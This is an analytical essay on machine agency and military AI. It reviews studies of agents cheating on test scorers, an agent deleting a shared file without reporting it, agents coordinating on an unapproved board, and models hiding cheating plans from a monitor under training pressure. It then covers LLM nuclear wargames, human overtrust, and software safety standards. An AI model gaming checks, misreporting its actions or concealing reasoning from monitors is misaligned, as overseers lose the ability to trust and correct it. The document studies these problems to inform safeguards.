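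Some of the spread outside controlled experiments may be due to selection. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, supposedly isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive a test's automatic scorer. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents probably wouldn't have found such a board unless they were already exploring how to cheat. Vaid's design avoids this problem because Vaid decided which agents would see a cheat.

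### Cheating rates from model to model

Gray Swan compares 20 models on ordinary tasks and reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal reports that in one scenario an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion, which counts as a success if free space is the only measure.

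The cheating rates published in December 2026 range from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs, and Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent. The margins of error are wide. The plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so the order of the best few models is uncertain, but margins of that size could not account for the gap between the highest and lowest rates. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

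Measured cheating rates also depend on how carefully people look. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found that 37.1 per cent of the apparent successes under ordinary instructions involved cheating. NIST, the US standards body, had found cheating in 0.3 per cent of its logs from a similar set of tasks. The two figures cover different models and measure different things, and NIST warns that its figure includes only the cheating its tool detected. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute reports finding cheating in every one of its capability evaluations.

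### Language models in a nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested models in a setting closer to war. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention, and then privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

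At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing badly. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline but won six of the eight with one, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline. Payne concedes that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so time pressure may not account for the whole difference.

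A model's move resulted in all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose all-out war once. In the other two cases, a rule meant to represent accidents and miscommunication replaced GPT-5.2's move with a more violent one, as it occasionally did to players' moves. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded but still limited nuclear campaign in the other. Someone who looked only at the outcomes would wrongly conclude that GPT-5.2 had chosen all-out war twice.

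In an earlier wargame study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of a model run eight imaginary countries for 14 days. All five models they tried, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are long out of date, so the results are now mostly of historical interest. Rivera and colleagues also cautioned that the wording of the prompts probably influenced what the models did, and that caution is still relevant.

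### Goals, imitation or a product of the test?

Payne reads the models' conduct as strategy. The models wrote about exploiting an opponent's weakness before doing so, which Payne calls "not anthropomorphism, but direct observation". The written reasoning alone is weak evidence because, as Vaid points out, it can leave out what caused a model's behaviour. The models' moves are stronger evidence. Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time when little was at stake, but usually went further than it had announced once the crisis turned nuclear. The cybersecurity tests offer similar evidence. When Kouremetis forbade cheating, some of the cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's own infrastructure. Trying another method when the first is blocked is a large part of what people mean by pursuing a goal.

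Other researchers can answer that the models are imitating the human writing they learned from. That writing includes Cold War strategy in which strategists discuss tactical nuclear weapons as usable, and a model asked to play a leader in a crisis will produce what such a leader might write. Vaid's agents may likewise have copied a method that happened to be in front of them. Most copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected, which is hard to explain if they were responding only to approval. But approval also mattered, since far more agents copied the same cheat when the record marked it as accepted.

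A third view is that the tests create the behaviour. No correct solution could pass the checks on Vaid's problems. Payne's instructions described one leader as unpredictable, and Gemini then wrote that unpredictability was its tool. In one scenario, the aggressor was told that the opportunity might not come again. But the tests can't fully explain the behaviour, because models behaved very differently under the same conditions. GPT-5.2 never presented unpredictability as a strategy, and Opus 5.5 didn't cheat on problems where GPT-5.6 Luna usually did. Faulty checks and deadlines also exist outside laboratories. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents built on the two companies' models took unauthorised actions online in a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute.

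These explanations can all be partly true. A model could learn from human writing how people pursue goals, then act in much the same way when a prompt gives it a goal. Chan's group would count that as some degree of agency, because the system acts as if it had an objective. Formosa's group would reply that the objective still came from somebody else.

### What the choice changes for a commander

A planning agent might be required to attach a recent image to every target it proposes, using a form that checks only for an attachment. If an officer discovers that the agent has been attaching pictures from last year, the commander should suspend the target list, find out whether anyone has already acted on it, and recheck the other targets. Those steps are the same whether the agent was pursuing a goal, copying old files or reacting to a badly designed form, and so is the danger to people living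 near a wrongly chosen building.

The explanation matters more for predicting what will go wrong next. If the agent is searching for whatever gets a target through the form, a form that checks dates may lead it to change the date on an old picture. If it is copying earlier work, the problem should be worst in units whose archives are full of approved old pictures. If it used an old picture only because no recent one existed, it should stop once one is available, though recent images are often missing in a war.

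The commander's technical staff can test these predictions by running the agent with an empty archive, with recent images available, and with a form that checks dates, changing one condition at a time as Vaid did. If the old pictures disappear when the archive is empty, copying is the more likely cause. A falsified date would suggest that the agent was searching for loopholes, and would be a good reason to check its other work for falsifications nobody asked for.

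The remedy also depends on whether the agent is copying or seeking loopholes. For copying, the obvious step is to remove bad examples from shared files, although Vaid did not test whether removing a rejected cheat stops the spread. For loophole-seeking, staff need a check that the agent can't see or alter, such as an analyst who pulls a fresh image for a random sample of targets. Telling the agent not to cheat is easy but unreliable. Kouremetis's strictest instructions, which listed forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure, cut cheating from 33 to 8.5 per cent overall but increased it in four models.

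Penalties can make the problem harder to see. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which training penalised models whenever a monitor read their written reasoning and found plans to cheat. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating but stopped writing down their plans. This can happen without any wish to deceive, because the penalty fell only on cheating that the monitor noticed. Training therefore favoured versions that cheated without mentioning it, just as it favoured the patrol drone that hovered. A commander who believed the agent was only imitating its colleagues might not think to look for hidden cheating.

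### From coding models to weapons

The cheating rates don't predict how often a drone will hit the wrong vehicle, because a heat-seeking missile doesn't read shared files and the Molniya's image-recognition code has no teammates to copy. Weapons like these are more vulnerable to unfamiliar scenes and enemy deception. They can also suffer from specification gaming if engineers trained them on a score, but the fault would usually be in the software before launch, so realistic trials might find it.

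The results are more relevant to agents that plan operations or prepare target lists, because those agents use the same kind of model and often work from shared records. The percentages still don't transfer directly, because all of Vaid's tasks were programming problems and Payne's games had invented countries and artificial rules for winning. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the argument that such cheating is a warning about more serious uses. That is plausible where the military task has the same weakness, such as a check that is easier to satisfy than the purpose behind it, but the argument is a poor guide to how a missile seeker will behave.

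The method of testing should transfer to other systems. Payne's results are a reason to test a planning agent with and without a deadline, and Vaid's are a reason to test it both alone and alongside other agents. Results for one model may not hold even for another from the same company. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8 per cent of Gray Swan's runs, while its Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released the same month, cheated in 18.6 per cent.

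## Does a human supervisor give a commander full control?

Governments usually respond to worries about loopholes, decoys and unfamiliar scenes by promising that a person will supervise the system, but supervisors can have very different jobs. One may study a building for an hour before approving a strike, while another watches forty drones on a screen and can only cancel attacks that have already begun.

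Officials often describe human supervisors as "in the loop" or "on the loop". In *The End of the Loop*, US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) argues that the Pentagon should abandon these terms because they set no minimum for what the human contributes, and because which term applies depends on which process the loop covers. Adaptive cruise control, for example, slows a car when it gets too close to the one in front. A driver doing exactly the same thing is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on the loop if the process is keeping a safe distance.

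### Five conditions and how to test them

DiNapoli would ask instead how far people keep control of the process. That depends on five conditions, and an army can test each of them:

- **Prediction.** The supervisor can foresee what the system will do. Testers can show supervisors unfamiliar scenes, ask them what the system will recommend, and then run it.
- **Independent information.** The supervisor has evidence that didn't come from the system. Testers can put wrong recommendations into an exercise and count how many the supervisor catches.
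- **Time.** The supervisor has long enough to use that evidence. Testers can time a proper check and compare it with the time available in a real operation.
- **Authority.** The supervisor is free to refuse. Inspectors can look up how often supervisors have refused, and what happened to their careers.
- **A working way to stop the system.** Crews can send the abort command during a drill, with jamming, and measure how long the system takes to stop.

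A supervisor usually needs all five conditions. If each held in 90 per cent of engagements, independently of the others, all five would hold in only about 59 per cent (0.9⁵). In practice they tend to fail together, because a surprise attack takes away time and information at once. All five would then hold in more than 59 per cent of engagements, but the failures would be concentrated in the most dangerous moments.

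The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority and the means to hold fire, but very little time or independent information. A supervisor who lacks the authority to refuse does little more than take the blame when the system fails.

### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested people who had authority and as much time as they wanted, but no independent information. Participants played a drone operator. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images, each shown for about two-thirds of a second with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which one it had carried.

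Participants gave an answer, received a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot's introduction warned them that the robot could make mistakes, but its opinions were in fact random.

When the robot disagreed, the 135 people in a university sample changed their answers 58 per cent of the time, and the 423 people in an online sample did so 67 per cent of the time. The online group's first answers were right in 65 per cent of rounds. After the robot disagreed, only 41 per cent of their final answers were right, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

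Changing one's mind here wasn't necessarily careless. The online participants rated the robot as better at the task than they were. Suppose someone is right 65 per cent of the time and believes the robot is right 85 per cent of the time. When the two disagree, the chance that the person is right is

0.65 × 0.15 / (0.65 × 0.15 + 0.35 × 0.85) ≈ 0.25

So anyone with that belief should switch. The belief was false, but nobody told participants which answers had been right, and they could no longer see the marked image. They couldn't predict the robot's errors, and they could check its opinion only against their own memory.

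Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task doesn't resemble real military targeting and that the participants weren't trained for it. People also don't always defer so readily. In an experiment reported in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, participants made a visual judgement and then got advice from another person or an algorithm. They reversed only 30 per cent of the choices the adviser disagreed with, and did so more often when their first choice had been wrong.

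### Cadets and aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person classified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser then offered an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

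People who knew least about AI changed their answers after its advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among people with moderate knowledge and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn infer that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. That is plausible, but these rates include changes for the better as well as for the worse, so the people who changed their answers most often were not necessarily misled most often.

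Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) studied the bad switches in *What is Human in Judgment*. In May 2025, they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough detail to settle the matter, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 per cent of the time and the comparison group about 18 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, knowledge of AI and practice scores.

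The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the young members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. A good supervisor should make this distinction, but the study can't show that military training was the cause, because the public had taken the survey three years earlier and mostly outside the United States. None of the cadets was tired, frightened or responsible for a real aircraft.

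Kahn and colleagues also report the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice, in about 45 per cent of trials in both groups. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. The figure is probably too high. The 516 trials behind the cadets' result are about as many as all the easy rounds with AI advice would produce, so they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and who rejected no advice by keeping that answer.

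Everyone in the easier aircraft rounds could compare the picture with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. This probably explains much of why the cadets rarely followed bad advice and the drone players usually did, though the studies differ in other ways.

### Do people check a tool more carefully?

Someone who thinks of a system as a mere tool might check its output closely, because a tool can't take responsibility for what it produces, or might not check it at all, since hardly anyone repeats a calculator's sums by hand.

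Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, come closest to testing this directly. They gave 813 human resources and finance managers 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. The documents were identical, but some managers were told that an AI tool had drafted them, others that an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 had, and others that a human employee called Alex had. On average, the label had no detectable effect on how well managers checked the documents.

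The employee label did seem to matter to managers whose organisations already list AI agents on their organisational charts. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding errors and penalises false alarms, these managers scored 0.44 when they thought a tool had written the documents and about 0.37 when they thought an AI employee had. With the employee label, they also asked for another review more often and assigned themselves less of the responsibility. A summary of the study by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy quotes a manager whose organisation has an agent named Kevin, and where people ask "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" when something goes wrong.

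This evidence is weak and comes from a paper its authors call preliminary. About 23 per cent of the managers in the original survey had AI agents on their charts. If the share was similar in the experiment, each label went to only about 60 such managers. Still, a headquarters that gives its planning agent a name and a place on the staff list may be taking a small risk for no obvious benefit.

Holbrook's experiments suggest that humanlike design has little effect. Whether the robot was in the room or on a screen made no difference. Online, participants reversed their answers in 68 per cent of disagreements with an expressive humanoid, 69 per cent with a talking machine that had no face, and 65 per cent with a machine that only displayed its verdict in a text box. The text box is the least humanlike of the three and the most like ordinary military software.

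In other settings, people can also see a system as more human without trusting it more. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) made a chatbot more humanlike. Users in every country they sampled attributed more human traits to it, but trust did not rise in all of them.

Whether people follow a machine's advice may depend more on what kind of mind they think it has than on how much of one. In Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, 410 Americans answered questions such as whether Colombia or Germany has more people. They could then change their answers after seeing advice attributed to ChatGPT, which actually came from earlier participants. They also rated ChatGPT's capacity for various mental states. Those who thought it more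 intelligent took its advice more often, while those who credited it with more feeling took it slightly less often. People who thought it might be conscious said they trusted it more, but they didn't take its advice more often. These correlations don't show that the beliefs caused the behaviour.

An officer can believe that targeting software has no desires or feelings and still defer to it because it seems intelligent. A low estimate of the software's agency does not prevent this deference.

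Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, found something similar among 62 US military cadets. For three months, 41 of the cadets worked with a robot adviser in a simulated command centre, and the other 21 worked with a human adviser. They then faced an imaginary war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. The adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians. About half of each group moved towards that option (20 cadets with a robot and 10 with a human).

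Some cadets advised by the robot wrote that they didn't trust "the morals of a computer", and one wrote that it "does not know moral correctness". Those cadets may have kept their original answers, but their group as a whole changed its answers about as much as the group with a human adviser. No group answered twice without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway.

### A thousand targets in a day

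American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign and more than 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). There are no public figures for AI's share of those targets, how many people reviewed them, or how long the reviews took. But the total helps in estimating how much work supervision would require.

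Suppose a reviewer can spend ten hours a day, or 600 minutes, checking targets. With *T* targets, *c* separate checks on each and *m* minutes per check, the number of reviewers needed is

*T* × *c* × *m* / 600

For 1,000 targets a day, that gives:

| Minutes per check | Reviewers needed for one check per target | Reviewers needed for two checks per target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 12 | 20 | 40 |
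| 30 | 50 | 100 |
| 120 | 200 | 400 |

A reviewer can read a summary and look at one picture in a minute, but comparing old and recent images, searching public records and asking an analyst about something odd could easily take half an hour.

The staffing matters because one attraction of targeting software is that it needs fewer people. Kahn and colleagues report that an Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of an American targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. If all 20 did nothing but check, they would have 12 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, compared with 20 hours for the 2,000. Most of the 2,000 surely weren't checking targets, but each had some chance of noticing that a barracks had become a school.

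The real workload could be lighter or heavier than the one in the table. Planners may have checked many of the targets before the war, which would save time, though a check goes out of date if the building's use changes. If software proposes three candidates for every target struck, the 12 minutes per target become four minutes per candidate. Time pressure also makes people depend more on AI, according to *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments.

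More time won't help a reviewer who has to apply a low standard. Early reports about Israel's Lavender program suggested that officers had only seconds to check each name. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If so, more time per name would have changed little unless reviewers could also require better evidence.

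The default rule determines what happens to targets the staff cannot properly check. Suppose they can properly check only 600 of 1,000. If each strike needs approval, the other 400 wait. If the system may strike unless somebody objects, it hits all 400 without a proper check. When staff are short, a move from approving strikes to monitoring them, which the revised targeting doctrine may allow, could therefore lead to unexamined strikes instead of delays.

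Accurate software creates a further problem, because reviewers get used to approving its recommendations. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Better software can still reduce the number of errors that get through, even if reviewers become less careful. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch 80 per cent of them, 20 errors get through. If only 10 are wrong and complacent reviewers catch half, 5 get through. But a commander who assumed that the reviewers were still catching 80 per cent would expect only 2.

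### Supervision that works

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and he was right. The system had apparently registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches. Petrov had a few minutes to think, and he had reasons to doubt the alarm: he knew that the system was new and had flaws, he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. He later said he had been far from certain. An officer with only the satellite alarm would have had much less reason to doubt it.

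People also make mistakes without a machine's help. Holbrook's participants were wrong in about a third of rounds before receiving the robot's advice, and following a robot that was 90 per cent accurate would have saved imaginary lives. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes as a case in which a crew rejected a machine's correct identification of an airliner. The official inquiry did not go that far, but the crew would have done better to trust the ship's data than their own expectations. A supervisor should therefore know when to defer to the machine as well as when to overrule it.

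One popular remedy is to make people think before they see the machine's answer, or to show it only if they ask. Holbrook and colleagues recommend both, citing an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overtrust. But their own participants had already committed to an answer before the robot disagreed, and most still gave way. Thinking first probably helps much more when people can go back and look at the evidence.

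Explanations can make human supervisors worse at catching an AI system's errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against a source document. Those who also received an explanation written by a language model relied on the answers more and missed more errors, while another kind of supporting information lowered reliance. A reviewer deciding whether a building is a barracks may therefore get more help from a photograph taken last week than from a fluent explanation of why it is one.

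A good interface can at least save time. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. When people saw the usual long list of the agent's steps, they missed small errors that had large effects. A new display that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but it didn't make them meaningfully more accurate. The saved time is useful if reviewers spend it on another check. If a commander uses it to raise the daily number of targets, reviewers will be more confident without being more accurate.

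Training looks more promising, because the cadets adjusted their trust to what they knew about testing. An army could give reviewers the system's measured error rate for the kind of target in front of them, including in fog or at night. It could also let them practise on cases where the system is known to fail, so they learn what its mistakes look like.

An army can test whether human review works by planting errors. Airport security software similarly adds fake images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. In a targeting exercise, staff could add recommendations to strike a clinic or an empty field. If a reviewer catches 45 out of 50, their true detection rate for similar errors is probably between 78 and 97 per cent. Frequent planted errors also give reviewers a reason to stay alert when real ones are rare. Outside exercises, the software would have to prevent anyone from acting on a planted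 target.

A second reviewer helps if they work from different evidence and don't know what the first one decided. Two officers reading the same stale database entry are likely to make the same mistake. The number of reviewers and the length of a proper check should then determine the daily limit on targets. With 40 reviewers each working 10 hours a day, two checks per target and 30 minutes per check, the limit is 400 a day. A commander who wants 1,000 would need 100 reviewers or a good reason to think shorter checks catch as many errors.

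None of these remedies is much use for a drone out of radio contact, or for a swarm too large for its crew to watch. An essay published by the Hoover Institution argues that people have most control over such weapons early, when they decide what to build, how to test it and how to train its users. That is true of control over the design, but a test engineer can't foresee who will be standing beside a targeted truck two years later. Where nobody can supervise the attack, the commander has to rely on limits set before launch.

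## Can strictness be set without settling how much agency a system has?

A limit on where a drone may fly works the same way whether or not the drone has purposes of its own. If most useful restrictions are like that, armies can decide how strict to be without first settling how much agency machines have. But a system with its own aims could be dangerous in ways that a faulty one is not, so rules that ignore agency may miss those dangers.

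### A high estimate points both ways too

People with a low estimate of machine agency disagree about whether it supports looser or stricter rules, and a high estimate would not settle the question either. If a planning agent really understands its orders and wants to carry them out, a commander might treat it like the paratroopers in Sicily and let it depart from a plan that has stopped making sense. But if the agent understands its orders just as well and also wants to stop anyone cancelling its plan, its understanding makes it more dangerous, because it can work out what its supervisors will check.

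Paul Scharre, a former soldier who studies autonomous weapons at the Center for a New American Security, sees a similar tension. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he writes that more intelligent systems can handle more kinds of situation but are harder to predict. He adds that a future machine with general intelligence might adapt to surprises as people do, but also create more serious problems of its own. His own estimate of machine agency seems low. In a talk urging caution about autonomous weapons, he called such a weapon "no more a legal agent than an M16 rifle", according to Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*.

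The current worries among people who build the most advanced models are mostly reasons for strictness. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources, who said that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. One researcher expected models smarter than people to "be able to trick us successfully". The sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" to satisfy whoever is monitoring them. OpenAI responded that it has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

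These sources are anonymous, gave no failure rates, and were not talking about weapons, but they have seen models that outsiders can't test. Sharing their worry also doesn't require a high estimate of agency, since training alone can produce hidden cheating.

A commander can't determine whether deployment rules should be stricter or looser from how much agency a system has alone. Agency may still matter in combination with other facts, such as the system's aims and how it has behaved so far.

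### How Military Standard 882E grades software

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as Military Standard 882E, already gives Pentagon engineers a way to decide how carefully to check software without taking a view on its agency. It applies to everything from vehicles to weapons when a contract requires it.

For hardware, engineers combine the severity of a possible accident with its probability. They can estimate how often a type of bolt will break from its track record. For a single software function, the standard calls such an estimate "difficult at best" and rules out basing it on past data. The standard instead replaces probability with the amount of control the software has over something dangerous.

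Severity has four categories. An accident is catastrophic if it could kill or permanently disable someone or cost at least $10 million, and critical if it could, for example, put three people in hospital. Marginal accidents cost somebody a day or more of work, and negligible ones don't. Engineers look up the severity and the degree of control in this matrix to find how much checking the software needs, from 1 (most) to 5 (none):

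| Control the software has | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: nobody can reliably step in to prevent an accident | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: independent safeguards have time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant: a person or device must complete the command, and independent backups exist | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential: the software only informs a decision | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
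| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At level 1, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. Level 2 drops the analysis of the code, and level 3 also drops the analysis of the design. Level 4 requires only safety testing.

The matrix is not absolute, because a programme can skip the checks it calls for. If a programme skips the level 1 checks, officials must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager must then either pay for the checks or ask a more senior authority to formally accept the risk. An urgent project could still go ahead without the checks if that authority accepted the risk.

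In the standard, "autonomous" means that nobody can step in, not that the software has goals. Chan and colleagues count directness of impact among their four features of agency, so by their definition the engineers are arguably measuring agency. But an engineer can fill in the matrix without asking whether the software acts for reasons of its own.

The Pentagon has amended the standard once since 2012. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, explains that Change 1, dated 27 September 2023, added civilian harm to the risks engineers should consider, and lists no change to the software matrix. By October 2024 a working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, expected a new edition, 882F, if officials approved one, but none appears to be public as of early December 2026.

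### Two programs in the matrix

An attack drone that searches a district for tanks and fires without a radio link could kill someone by mistake, so the severity is catastrophic. Nobody can step in, so the software is autonomous and needs level 1 checks. If the Army adds a link and a supervisor who has time to stop an attack, the software becomes semi-autonomous, but it stays at level 1 because the possible harm is still catastrophic. It would move to level 2 only if a person or a separate device had to complete each command to fire, with independent backups in case the software failed.

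A target-ranking program is harder to place. It only informs a decision, which suggests the "influential" row and level 3. But the standard reserves that row for "safety-related" information, which it defines as involving marginal or negligible harm, and a wrong recommendation can kill. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021) states that software providing information on which lives depend can at best count as redundant. That would put the program at level 2.

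It belongs there only if the independent checks exist. They probably do when analysts have a recent photograph, another source of intelligence and half an hour. If an officer has only ninety seconds and the program's own summary, the checks don't exist, and an engineer could argue for treating the program as semi-autonomous, which would make its level 1, the same as the drone's. Another engineer might disagree, because the standard's description of semi-autonomous software fits warning displays better than target lists. In either case, a human signature at the end of the process is not enough to lower the level.

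For safety-critical work at an Air Force test centre, the Department of the Air Force (2026) puts the probability of human error between 0.001 and 0.1. Engineers who rely on a person as a main safeguard are not allowed to rate an accident as less likely than "occasional". Under Standard 882E, an occasional accident that could kill someone is a high risk. The rule covers work at the test centre, not combat, where people would probably make more mistakes.

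Machine learning creates a further difficulty. Nagy and Sivapragasam, both Navy engineers, think it would probably be impossible to complete the level 1 checks on learned software, because nobody can work out what it will do by reading it. They suggest giving the software less control or reducing the harm it could do. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024) listed guidance and requirements for AI among the things still missing.

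If this argument is right, an army with a learned targeting system has two honest choices. It can restrict the system until a lower level of checking is enough, or it can record a high risk and find someone willing to accept it.

### The damage before anyone can stop it

Scharre's account of operational risk distinguishes a mistake that kills one person from one that kills a thousand, which the standard's top category does not. He divides risk into the probability that a system stops doing what its operator intended and the damage it could do before somebody corrects it. The damage depends on what the weapon attacks and where, how fast it fires, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel, and how long people take to step in.

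Consider a reusable drone that carries 40 small missiles. Let *p* be the probability that it starts attacking the wrong targets during a mission, *r* the number of attacks it makes per minute, *h* the deaths per wrong attack, *t* the minutes until somebody stops it and *M* the number of missiles on board. The expected number of deaths per mission from such failures is

*p* × *h* × min(*r* × *t*, *M*)

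where "min" means the smaller of the two figures, since the drone can't fire missiles it doesn't have. Suppose it fails once in 1,000 missions, attacks twice a minute and kills three people each time:

| How people control the drone | Wrong attacks per failure | Deaths per failure | Expected deaths per 1,000 missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each attack and notices after one mistake | 1 | 3 | 3 |
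| A supervisor takes five minutes to stop it | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Nobody can contact it, and it carries 40 missiles | 40 | 120 | 120 |
| Nobody can contact it, and it carries 4 missiles | 4 | 12 | 12 |

The software is equally reliable in all four cases. The drone with 40 missiles and no link would have to fail only once in 40,000 missions to be as safe as the one whose attacks a person approves. Testers would need about 120,000 trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident of that. Loading four missiles instead of 40 removes nine-tenths of the expected deaths without any trials.

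That comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the smaller load. If the army flies ten times as many missions to make up for the missing missiles, the expected deaths return to the original total, unless someone uses the extra pauses between flights to examine the results and grounds the drone after the first failure.

Scharre also warns that identical systems can share a flaw. Suppose an army sends out 50 of the fully loaded drones. If they fail independently, there is about a 5 per cent chance that at least one will fail, and usually it will be only one. If they share a flaw that makes them all respond to the same false signal, the chance of a failure is 0.1 per cent, but all 50 fail together and kill 6,000 people. The expected number of deaths is six in both cases. A government that wanted to avoid starting a war by accident would have good reason to fear the shared flaw more.

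### Four combinations of agency and rules

Agency affects this calculation by changing the inputs. A system with aims of its own might fail more often, choose more harmful targets, or hide a failure so that people take longer to stop it. For simplicity, suppose such aims make the drone fail once in 100 missions instead of once in 1,000.

Strict rules cost lives too. Suppose a drone with only four missiles leaves some enemy weapons intact, and these kill 50 of the army's own soldiers over 1,000 missions. The total deaths per 1,000 missions are then:

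| | Loose rules: 40 missiles | Strict rules: 4 missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Low agency: fails once in 1,000 missions | 120 | 12 + 50 = 62 |
| High agency, with aims of its own: fails once in 100 missions | 1,200 | 120 + 50 = 170 |

The strict rule is better in both rows, so an army could adopt it without knowing which row it was in. That would change if the smaller load led to the deaths of 500 soldiers. The strict total would then be 512 in the first row, far worse than the loose rule's 120, and 620 in the second, still much better than 1,200. The right choice would therefore depend on agency. An army that wanted the fewest deaths should choose the strict rule only if it thought the chance of being in the second row was above about 40 per cent.

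Someone who expects AI systems to understand their orders could object that the second row assumes bad aims. A system that shared its commander's purpose might fail only once in 10,000 missions. Loose rules would then lead to 12 deaths and strict ones to about 51, even with the less deadly restriction. The objection is a good one, but the army would need about 30,000 trials without a failure as evidence of the lower failure rate. The same evidence would justify looser rules for a drone with no agency.

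In the table, a soldier's death also counts the same as a bystander's, but the law of war and most people's morality don't treat the two as exactly equal. Giving bystanders more weight would favour strictness in both rows.

### Safeguards for either case

Limits on area, time and ammunition are useful whatever the cause of a failure. They matter most when they don't depend on the software they restrain. A drone with fuel for ten minutes can't spend an hour over a town, whether because of a corrupted map or on purpose.

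A shut-off is also worth having whether a system's agency is low or high, although high agency affects how engineers should build it. For a drone with a faulty sensor, an abort command that the main program obeys may be enough. If the program might have a reason to ignore the command, engineers should put the shut-off on a separate circuit that the program can't alter. That circuit would also work when the main program crashes, so it is useful even in a system without goals.

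Logs and testing are also worthwhile however much agency a system has. Investigators need logs to find ordinary faults, and a copy that the system can't edit protects against accidental damage as well as concealment.

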